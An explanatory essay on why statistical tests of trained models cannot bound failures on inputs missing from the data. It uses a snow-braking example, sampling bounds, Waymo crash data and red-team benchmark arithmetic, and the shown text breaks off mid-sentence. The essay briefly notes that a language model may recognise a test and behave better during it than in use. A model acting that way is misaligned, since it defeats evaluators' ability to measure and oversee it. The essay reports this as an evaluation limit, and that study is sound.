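# What statistical testing cannot show about AI models: inputs outside the data

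## What a statistical test of a trained model measures

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples, not from rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Developers cannot easily tell from a large model's weights how often it will be wrong, so they run the trained model on a sample of inputs, count the errors and infer an error rate, much as a pollster infers the views of an electorate from a thousand voters.

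A statistical inference from a test sample applies only to the population the sample came from. Polls have the same limit, but it matters more for trained models because their training and test examples usually come from the same source. If that source lacks some kind of input, the model wasn't trained on it and the test doesn't include it.

### Inputs, samples and risk

A car that brakes automatically for pedestrians might use a model that receives a camera image and answers "brake" or "do not brake". The *input space* is the set of all inputs that the model could receive. Here, it is every image the camera could produce, including images of static, the inside of a garage and streets that nobody has built yet. Even a camera with a million pixels, each only black or white, could produce 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different images.

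Most of those images will never turn up. A *distribution* assigns probabilities to inputs according to how often each kind turns up under stated circumstances, such as weekday traffic in Madrid. Its *support* is the part of the input space to which it gives positive probability. The support of Madrid traffic includes taxis in the rain but, for practical purposes, excludes dog sleds.

*Independent sampling* means that every draw comes from the same distribution and no draw affects another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of picking voters uniformly at random from everyone eligible to vote in the United States. It also describes why this is hard in practice: some voters do not answer, populations change over time, and it is not clear what a random sample of spoken English sentences would be. With road scenes, the common mistake is to count each video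 frame as a separate observation, when thirty consecutive frames of one junction are closer to one observation than to thirty.

To count errors one needs a *loss*, a number for how bad an output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian incurs a loss of 1. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

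R_P(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P,

where f is the model, x an input, y the right answer for it and P the distribution. With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is simply the probability of failure. If the braking model decides wrongly on one Madrid scene in 500, its risk in Madrid is 0.2%. The subscript P is easy to overlook. The same model, with the same weights, has a different risk in Oslo, and there is no such thing as its error rate apart from some distribution.

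Nobody can compute the risk exactly, since nobody possesses the whole distribution. Training therefore works on a stand-in, the average loss over a sample of n labelled examples:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

This average is the *training loss*. In the braking case, training might run through 80,000 labelled scenes and shift the weights a little each time the model gets one wrong, or nearly wrong. (In practice developers minimise a smoother loss than the 0-or-1 count, because the count itself is computationally very hard to minimise.)

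A low training loss proves little by itself. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) points out that a sufficiently complex model can learn its entire training set and capture nothing of general use. Developers therefore use a *held-out test*, in which they set aside some of the labelled scenes before training and run the finished model on them afterwards. The average loss on those scenes is an unbiased estimate of the risk, provided that those scenes played no part in building the model.

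That condition has become hard to meet. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that when a model is trained on much of the internet, even a developer who keeps the test questions out of the training data may have trained on the sources those questions came from, and that a secret test set can leak over time, partly through repeated use. Leakage is separate from the limitation discussed here, which applies even to a completely fresh test.

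A tester with *black-box access* can supply inputs and observe outputs but does not look at the weights. In *black-box sampling*, the tester draws inputs at random from some distribution, runs the model on them and uses only the outputs.

### Three distributions

When people talk about a model's "accuracy", they often don't distinguish between three distributions. The *training distribution* gives the probability of each input appearing in the training data, the *test distribution* in the test data, and the *deployment distribution* in real use. For example, a company might train a car's braking model on scenes from Spanish roads, test it on other scenes from the same roads, and sell the car in Norway.

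D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the standard held-out test as a kind of contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the contract covers only aggregate performance, a model that fails on every scene with a cyclist can still score 99% if cyclists appear in one scene out of a hundred and it handles the rest correctly. The restriction to the training distribution is more serious, because users care about performance in deployment. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that a claim about the performance of a system in use is a claim about the deployment distribution, and that a claim that goes beyond the conditions of the evaluation needs further evidence. Their case is automated driving,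 where those conditions include weather, geography and type of road.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the deployment distribution and the training or test distribution. *When not to use machine learning* (2022) suggests a simple check for it, which is to mix examples from the two distributions and see whether a person can easily tell which one each example came from. If so, the distributions differ. A failure to tell them apart doesn't show that they match, because they may differ in ways that no person notices.

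### A random split shares its gaps

Most developers get their test data by splitting a dataset. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) defines a test split as one in which the training and test data are both drawn at random from the same dataset. Suppose the company has 100,000 recorded scenes, shuffles them, trains on 80,000 and keeps 20,000 for testing. A kind of scene that makes up 5% of the recordings will make up about 5% of each part. Any kind missing from the recordings will be missing from both parts, so the test data has the same gaps as the training data.

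Because the shuffle makes the two parts alike, the score is a fair estimate of the risk on scenes of that kind, but it carries no information about scenes of another kind. Lones gives the example of photographs that were all taken outdoors on a sunny day. He adds a less visible case, in which the same piece of equipment collected both the training and the test data. A model may then come to depend on quirks of that equipment, and no evaluation on the test set can detect this dependence.

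A study of chest X-rays shows how large the undetected fault can be. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of children's X-rays, labelled normal or pneumonia and divided into a training pool and an official test set. They trained a classifier on only the properties of the image files, such as dimensions, size and compression settings, and not on the images themselves. When they repeatedly held out a fifth of the training pool for testing, the classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992, where guessing gives 0.5. On the official test set it scored 0.496. Something about how the files were made predicted the diagnosis in the training pool but not in the official test set. Testing on held-out files from the pool could not expose this, because those files had the same peculiarity.

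Vangala and colleagues also trained a second classifier to guess which part of the collection an X-ray came from, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. It scored 0.697 at telling the pool from the official test set, but only 0.542 at telling apart the two parts the researchers had split the pool into. They could not determine what caused this first difference because the published records do not say how the images were collected.

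The effect also occurs outside images. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) examines small language models that learn addition. When a model is trained on a random 80% of all two-digit sums and tested on the remaining 20%, every test sum is new to it, but the training sums already contain every rule for a single column (these two digits, with or without a carry, give this digit and this carry). A simple baseline that recombines these rules gets every sum in the random test set right, but fails when certain carry patterns are deliberately withheld from training. The language models themselves later fail on three-digit sums, a failure that the random test did not predict.

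### Test data where there were no training data

Matters are quite different if the test covers a region that the training did not. Then the test can reveal failure, and often does. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime road scenes and tested them, with no further training, on 496 snowy ones. They scored the detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects or reports objects that are not there. Compared with clear weather, the overall score in snow was 16% to 24% lower, but the average hides a wide spread:

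| Object | Loss of average precision in snow, across the five detectors |
|---|---|
| Cars | 0 to 0.5% |
| People | 1 to 11% |
| Trucks | 24 to 40% |
| Buses | 45 to 66% |

The clear and snowy scenes come from different datasets, so the streets and cameras changed along with the weather. But the detectors' overall performance fell by at most 3% on foggy scenes from the second dataset, which suggests that the change of dataset is not the main cause of the drop in snow. The bus results are based on only 68 buses, so they are less certain.

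In *SnowyLane* (2025), lane detectors trained on 10,000 summer frames still traced lanes well in the 2D image when there was a little snow, but their 3D performance fell by about 90%. The white roadside posts, which stand out against summer grass, disappear against snow. Some of what the detectors had learned carried over, notably that the rural roads in the dataset always have two lanes of a fixed width.

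A model does not always fail in conditions missing from its training data. Mahin and colleagues' detectors found cars in snow about as well as in sunshine, but they did worse with buses. Nobody could have learned of this difference from the clear-weather scores alone, without testing on snowy scenes.

### Rare regions and absent regions

The difference between inputs that are rare in the data and inputs that are missing from them matters a good deal. Public driving datasets include both cases for snow. *Brno Urban Dataset* (Ligocki, Jelinek and Zalud, 2021) lists no snow for the KITTI and Waymo collections, a few snowy sessions in about 1,000 kilometres of driving for the Oxford collection, and only winter driving for a Canadian collection called CADC. Ligocki and colleagues attribute the general scarcity of snow to where the research happens, since snow is not a problem on California's roads.

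If one scene in 1,000 is snowy, a random test of 3,000 scenes will contain about three snowy ones, and a test of 300,000 will contain about 300. A larger test therefore provides more data on a rare region, but if no scene is snowy, it will not add any snowy scenes. Here, a *region without data* is a set of inputs with zero or negligible probability under both the training and the test distribution. The definition includes "negligible" because a test of 3,000 scenes will almost certainly contain none from a region with a probability of one in a billion.

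*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) measures rare and absent inputs together, as the share of deployment probability that falls on situations appearing fewer than τ times in the data. The tester picks the threshold τ. Setting τ = 1 counts only situations that never occurred, while raising it to 50 adds those that occurred too rarely to support a decent estimate. In experiments on recognising people's activities from wearable sensors, the share rose sharply as the threshold rose, and it was larger when the researchers described the situations in finer detail.

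Whether an input is outside the data depends on how it is described. Almost every new photograph is absent from the data if photographs are compared pixel by pixel, but a snowy street has many matches if it is described as "a street by day". Testers need a description that separates inputs the model treats differently, and with black-box access nobody knows that description in advance.

An *out-of-distribution input* is one that the training distribution would produce with zero or negligible probability. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, note that the term covers two different cases. The input may have nothing to do with the task, like an X-ray fed to a braking system, or it may be a valid instance of the task of a kind that the training data didn't cover, like a snowy street with a child crossing it. In the second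 case, there is a correct answer that the car has to give.

### The braking example

Suppose a company records road scenes in a region where it never snows. It shuffles them, trains a pedestrian-braking model on one part and tests it on 3,000 scenes drawn at random from the rest. The model decides correctly on all of them. The company may then claim, by a standard calculation and with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than about 0.1% of scenes of that kind. It then sells the system in a country where 20% of scenes are snowy.

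The claim to examine is that the model's behaviour in snow was neither tested nor determined by training. The 0.1% bound does not apply to snowy scenes, because none could have entered the sample. No snowy scene contributed to the training loss either, so two models could agree on every recorded scene and still differ on whether to brake for a child in a snowstorm. The lack of a test would matter less if training had settled what the model does in snow, and the gap in training would matter less if the test had included snow and could have revealed a failure there.

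Both halves concern random draws from a distribution without snow, but a tester can also choose inputs deliberately. The company could have sent a car to Norway in January, for example, to test it on snow. D'Amour and colleagues use the name *stress tests* for evaluations on inputs that the tester designs for the purpose. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, treats the choice between typical inputs and deliberate probes for failure as dependent on what the evaluation is for.

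## How a sampling bound works and what rare failures cost

The company in the braking example saw no failures in 3,000 scenes and claimed, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was at most about 0.1%. That claim follows from a few lines of arithmetic, which we can also use to calculate how many scenes a stronger claim would require.

### From a clean test to a bound

Let p be the unknown probability that the model fails on a scene from the test distribution. It handles one scene correctly with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, it handles n scenes in a row correctly with probability

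(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean scenes is about one in 12 trillion, so a clean test all but excludes a failure rate that high. If p is 0.01%, the chance is 74%, and a clean test hardly counts against it. Testers usually draw the line at the rate that would have left a clean test only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

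p ≈ 3/n.

The *zero-failure bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible, at the chosen confidence, with a test that found no failures. For a test of 3,000 scenes, it is 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, who set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of scenes tested, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 scenes without a failure.

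The 95% confidence level means that a model with a true failure rate above 0.1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 scenes without an error. It does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of failing that rarely, because that chance also depends on how common models that reliable were before testing.

### Tests with failures, and losses in between

A test with some failures needs a longer calculation, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The upper end of the *Clopper-Pearson interval* after k failures is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have only a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the value at which k or more failures would have only a 2.5% chance. A tester who cares only about the upper end can use 5% instead of 2.5%, which gives the zero-failure bound when k = 0. One failure in 3,000 scenes raises this bound from 0.10% to 0.16%,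 and five failures raise it to 0.35%, about twice the observed rate.

Kaur applies the interval to a figure that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 for its language model Claude 2. On 328 test prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model), Anthropic found four where the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and reported only how many prompts produced a more harmful response. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which matters because responses are what users receive.

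Sometimes a loss can take values between 0 and 1, for instance according to how late the car brakes. *Hoeffding's inequality* covers this case. For n independent losses between 0 and 1,

Pr(|average loss in the test − risk| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% with n = 3,000 gives an ε of about 2.5 percentage points, 25 times the zero-failure bound for a test of the same length. The inequality is so loose because it holds for every possible pattern of losses, including half zeros and half ones, which makes the average fluctuate most. Testers can do better when the risk is small. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* uses a related inequality in which the required sample size shrinks in proportion to the risk.

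### What the bounds assume

All of these calculations need independent trials. If the 3,000 scenes are really 100 short clips of thirty nearly identical frames, the company has something like 100 trials, and its bound is about 3%. Partial resemblance costs less, but it still costs. The standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of similar items in a cluster and ρ the correlation between them. Test authors often write prompts for language models as variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur calculates, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153.

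The distribution and the model also have to stay fixed during the test. A company that records half its scenes in spring and half in autumn gets a bound on the average failure rate over both seasons, not on the rate in either season.

The bound also depends on whether the people checking the car's decisions recognise its failures. If they overlook half of the wrong decisions, 3,000 apparently clean scenes support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%. If they always overlook one kind of failure, they won't find it however many scenes they check.

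Finally, the test must not have guided the training. Suppose the company builds 100 versions of its model, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and runs them all on 3,000 scenes. About five will have no failures by luck. If the company then sells one of those and quotes its clean test, it claims more confidence than the test supports.

### Doing without a fresh test set

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* examines what an evaluator can learn when the model may have been trained on the test data. The developer and the evaluator have the same labelled sample. The developer may have used it in any way, and the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on it.

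The main result is that accurate evaluation is then possible only if the distribution places nearly all its probability on a limited number of distinct inputs. The proof compares two models that are both right on every input in the sample. On all other inputs, one is always right and the other always wrong. The evaluator sees the same outputs from both models, so it has to give them the same estimate. That estimate must be badly off for at least one of them unless the inputs outside the sample have very little total probability.

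Some real distributions meet the condition, such as the paper's example of questions to a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask what a monthly pass costs, so the answer matters even if the model memorised it. Words follow a similar pattern, with 10,000 of them making up nearly 93% of all occurrences in a large collection of Reddit posts. Street images for a braking test don't meet the condition unless testers can sort them into a manageable number of groups and the model treats the images in each group alike. Even where the condition holds, the necessary sample grows with the number of common inputs, whereas the sample needed for a fresh test set does not.

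The evaluator can learn more by testing the model on new inputs, even without knowing the right answers, if those answers follow a rule with a helpful structure. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the right answer is whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. The answer for any string x can be worked out from the answers for a random string z and for the string made by flipping the digits of x wherever z has a one. The evaluator can ask the model about many such pairs, work out an answer for x from each, and take the majority. If the model is right on most strings, the majority answer follows the rule even where the model's own answer is wrong.

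The evaluator then checks these corrected answers against the old labelled sample and measures how often the model's answers differ from the corrected ones on fresh unlabelled strings. The two error rates together give an upper estimate of the risk. Memorising the old sample no longer helps the developer, because the corrected answers must follow a single rule of the expected form. The paper proves this for algebraic rules of this kind, which are very different from deciding whether a car should brake.

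### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors ran into the cost of rare failures well before machine learning did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. It would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a tester would have to wait for a single failure:

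| Units running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A more usual requirement for flight control is one failure in a billion hours, which is ten times less strict. Showing that a system meets it under the zero-failure bound still takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one unit.

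Butler and Finelli also looked for ways around the problem. One was to extrapolate from debugging, since a program fails less often after each repair. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

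Another option is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that receives few inputs. If the system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes a little over a year. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so testing would again take more than a million years.

Butler and Finelli assumed that a tester could rarely afford more than ten units. This assumption is weaker for trained models, because running 10,000 copies of a program in a data centre is not unusual. But the tester still has to supply independent, realistic inputs for all the copies and know the right answer for each input. Butler and Finelli had already observed that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

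Testing can verify less extreme requirements. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions the computer system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. That system was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, the same number as in the braking test. Littlewood would restart the count after every repair, because a repair can introduce a new fault and the earlier results are no evidence about it. The same reasoning applies to a model retrained after the test.

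Littlewood adds that a long run without failure supports only modest claims about the future, a problem that he and Lorenzo Strigini had studied in 1993. A short calculation shows how modest. Suppose that before the test every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean scenes, the model has a 91% chance of getting through another 300 without a failure, a 50% chance of getting through another 3,000, and a 9% chance of getting through another 30,000. Someone with good independent reasons to trust the model could start from a more favourable assumption and reach a better forecast, but the extra confidence would come from those reasons, not the test.

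### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the same calculation to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the report's figures as cited in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the zero-failure bound, a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

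Showing that the cars are better takes far longer. Suppose their true rate of fatal accidents is 20% lower than that of human drivers. Over 5 billion miles, we would expect about 44 deaths instead of 55, and it takes roughly that many miles to distinguish the difference from chance. The same fleet would need well over 200 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide the evidence on deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

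Ten years later, the mileage is far greater. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe how they matched the human figures to the same kinds of vehicle, roads and places. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, or about three compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

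These are the company's own figures, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles that a person would normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

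So driving data can settle the question for common crashes, and by now largely for serious injuries. Deaths are another matter. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one from September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death in all 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above RAND's human benchmark. (That benchmark covers every kind of American road, so it isn't a close match for city taxis in any case.)

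Waymo also did not overcome Kalra and Paddock's objection, which was about proving safety before release, because most of its evidence came from carrying passengers. That evidence is also limited to the conditions in which the taxis drove. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that these were city roads Waymo had already mapped.

### What a clean red-team test is worth

The same arithmetic applies when developers test language models for harmful answers. In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke such answers, often with a fixed list of prompts called a benchmark. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's beliefs about the model.

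The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is the worse kind, which gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the prompts, or it is the better kind, which does so only r times as often, where r is less than 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean test is the chance of a clean test from the worse model divided by the chance from the better one:

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the better model. Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. Suppose the worse model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and the better one once in 2,000. If the test finds no harmful answers, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two models equally likely should then lower the probability that the tested model is the worse one from 50% to 44%.

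The change is small partly because Kaur chose two hypothetical models that are hard to tell apart. Against a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59. The zero-failure bound for the same test is 0.57%, and both of Kaur's models have failure rates well below it.

Harms that occur more often give a very different result. If the worse model fails once in 100 prompts, 520 clean prompts bring the ratio down to 0.07, and even odds fall to about 7%. Kaur lists the number of clean prompts that various claims require, with r at one half:

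| What the clean test should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the worse model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model with this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

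How much testing must cut the odds that a model is dangerous depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one needs a hundredfold cut.

For any budget there is also a *boundary rate*, below which no affordable clean test makes the required difference. If N is the largest number of independent prompts a tester can run and τ the likelihood ratio that the test must reach, the boundary rate is about

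−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)).

With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, a tester cannot even halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, since nobody has good figures. If one is, developers need another kind of evidence rather than a longer list of prompts.

Kaur uses the same calculation to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. For harms that occur in around 1% of answers, a few hundred clean prompts are substantial evidence. Kaur finds that at this rate a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. The worse model would have produced about five harmful answers, so a run with only one also favours the better model, but less strongly. For harms rarer than about one in 750 prompts, a run with one harmful answer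 carries more evidence than a clean run.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The analysis so far assumes a fixed list of prompts, but a skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may need far fewer attempts to find a failure. Let q₁ be the probability that an attack succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed attack has the likelihood ratio (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), so how strong this evidence is depends on the gap between q₁ and q₀.

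Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed attacks lower the odds less than that one did. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attack is no evidence either way. Evaluators often publish only the success rate against unsafe models, which is 90% in all three cases.

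To measure q₁, evaluators need a reference model that they know can do the harm. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but hardly ever report how often their attacks succeed against them. A hundred attempts count as only one trial if the attacker learns from each reply. If the model being tested can recognise a test and behave better during it, the success rate from the reference model will overstate the evidence a failed attack provides.

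### Eight test suites

Kaur then compared eight widely used test suites with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are long enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of finishing without a harmful answer, but none is long enough to achieve this for a rate of one in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

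Comparing the harm rates of two models is harder than setting a limit on the rate of one. If a developer halves a harm rate of 1%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and the best of the eight suites has a 59% chance. A reliable comparison, with an 80% chance of detection, would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit measures the suites' length more than their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates rather than measuring them, and the suites do not all test for the same thing. XSTest, for example, uses harmless prompts to test whether a model refuses too often. These limitations do not affect the conclusion that the suites are adequate for a harm rate of one in 100 and far too short for one in 10,000, because it follows from the number of items alone.

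Adding more prompts of the same kind would make the test long enough, but it would not make the prompts resemble the inputs the model receives in use. Kaur compared two of the attack benchmarks with 9,089 questions that real users had put to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. The benchmarks may be closer to real attacks, since ordinary users are not attackers. All these bounds concern failures that are rare among the inputs a test could have drawn, so a longer test in the snowless region would not extend the braking company's bound to snow.

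## Why the bound does not reach unsampled inputs

No amount of testing without snow can put a bound on a braking system's failure rate in snow, because a system that always fails in snow could produce the same test results as one that never does.

### Two systems with the same test results

Suppose every scene has a pedestrian in the car's way, so braking is always the right decision. System A brakes in every scene. System B brakes in every scene except those with snow. The company has one of the two systems, does not know which, and tests it on 3,000 scenes from a region where it never snows.

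Either system brakes all 3,000 times, and would do the same on any other 3,000 scenes from that region, or on 3 million. Every possible test result is therefore as probable under B as under A. The likelihood ratio is 1 at any sample size, so an engineer who thought A and B equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards. Any procedure that turns the results into an estimate, however clever, must give the same estimate for both systems. In the country where 20% of scenes are snowy, A's risk is 0 and B's is 20%. An estimate of 0 would be 20 percentage points too low for B, and even the best compromise, 10%, is wrong by 10 points for either system.

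Santos-Grueiro (2026) states in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two hypotheses about a language model give the same probabilities to everything a test could record, no decision rule based on those records can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro adds that tests can still find failures and put an upper bound on how often they occur under the tested conditions. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently in use, even if the tester chose realistic inputs.

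B is an extreme case, but systems that fail on 3% or 60% of snowy scenes fit the results just as well. The engineer may have good reasons to consider B far-fetched, such as experience with similar models in snow. Those reasons should inform the odds assigned before the test, and results from scenes without snow do not strengthen or weaken them.

### Why the argument spares the zero-failure bound

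This argument may seem to undermine the 0.1% bound even for snowless roads. No test covers every input, so we could always imagine a system that fails only on the scenes the company happened not to draw.

A random sample is likely to reveal a failure that affects a large enough share of scenes. Suppose System C fails whenever the pedestrian is pushing a pram, and prams appear in 1% of the company's scenes. C agrees with A on the other 99%, but a random test of 3,000 scenes would almost certainly include some prams.

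A clean test thus limits the total probability, under the test distribution, of all the scenes on which the system fails. C's failures have a probability of 1%, which the test almost rules out. B never brakes in snow, but its failures have a probability of zero under that distribution, so B satisfies the 0.1% bound and any stricter one.

Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a similar result about training. The proof considers two tasks whose right answers are opposite on one set of inputs and the same everywhere else. That set has zero probability in training and a positive probability in deployment. A training method receives the same data for both tasks, so it cannot produce a different model for each. Whatever the model answers on an input in the set, it is wrong in one of the two tasks. The argument about A and B differs in that it keeps the right answers fixed and varies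 the model.

Zhao's result assumes that nothing restricts the right answers in the region without data. If we know something that connects the answers there to the answers elsewhere, for instance that a car must brake for pedestrians in any weather, we can rule out one of the two tasks. But then the guarantee comes partly from that knowledge, and the training method has to use it.

### When snow is rare in the test

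Now suppose the company's region does get snow, but only in one scene in 10,000. A random test can then distinguish A from B if it includes a snowy scene. We can calculate how much a tester loses if it doesn't.

Let ε be the probability of snow in the test and δ its probability in deployment. Let L be the difference between the two systems' average losses on snowy scenes, and m the number of scenes tested. However the tester analyses the results, for at least one of the two systems the estimate of the deployment risk will miss the true value by an expected amount of at least

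(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof uses a standard technique named after the statistician Lucien Le Cam, which turns an estimate into a guess between two possibilities:

1. The deployment risks of A and B differ by δL, because the systems differ only in snow.
2. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which system the tester gets. We read the tester's estimate as a guess at the system whose true risk is nearer.
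3. With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ the test contains no snow. The results are then the same for both systems, so the guess is wrong half the time.
4. A wrong guess means that the estimate is closer to the wrong system's risk, and so it misses the true risk by at least half the gap, δL/2.

Multiplying (1 − ε)ᵐ by 1/2 and by δL/2 gives the bound. The bound is an average over the coin toss, so the expected error for at least one of the systems must be that large.

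In the braking example, ε is 0.0001, m is 3,000, δ is 0.2, and L is 1 because B fails on every snowy scene and A on none. The probability that the test contains no snow is about 0.74, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.74, or about 3.7 percentage points. The proof leaves out the error that remains when the guess is right, so the true figure is higher. An estimate's distances from 0 and from 20% always add up to at least 20 points, so including both doubles the bound to 7.4 points.

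The bound puts numbers on the difference between a rare region and an absent one:

| Scenes tested | Chance of drawing no snow, if 1 scene in 10,000 is snowy | Lower bound on expected error in that case | Lower bound if the test distribution has no snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% | 3.7 points | 5 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 points | 5 points |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.25 points | 5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.0002 points | 5 points |

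On average, the company has to draw 1/ε scenes, here 10,000, before the first snowy one. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, it needs about 30,000. A single snowy scene exposes B, which always fails in snow, but a system that fails on one snowy scene in ten would be harder to catch. The scenes that expose it are ten times rarer, so the company would need about 300,000. (That system is also less dangerous, with a deployment risk of 2%.)

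In this example, the zero-failure bound can be correct and still mislead a buyer. When one test scene in 10,000 is snowy, B's risk under the test distribution is 0.01%, a tenth of the company's claimed upper limit. B's risk in deployment is 20%, because snow is 2,000 times as common there. Statisticians call this ratio the density ratio.

### What the bound says about choosing inputs

The bound describes a worst case. It shows that a random test cannot reliably separate some pair of systems, A and B, but it does not show that developers are likely to produce anything like B. A real model that fails to detect pedestrians in snow may also do badly in thick fog or against a white wall, and a test without snow might reveal these weaknesses. Such a test could not expose B, because the proof requires B to match A perfectly outside snow. Applying the 3.7 points to an actual product therefore requires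 some reason to think that a system like B could occur in practice.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn at random. Suppose instead that the tester can choose each input in the light of the model's earlier answers. The corresponding lower bound is much smaller:

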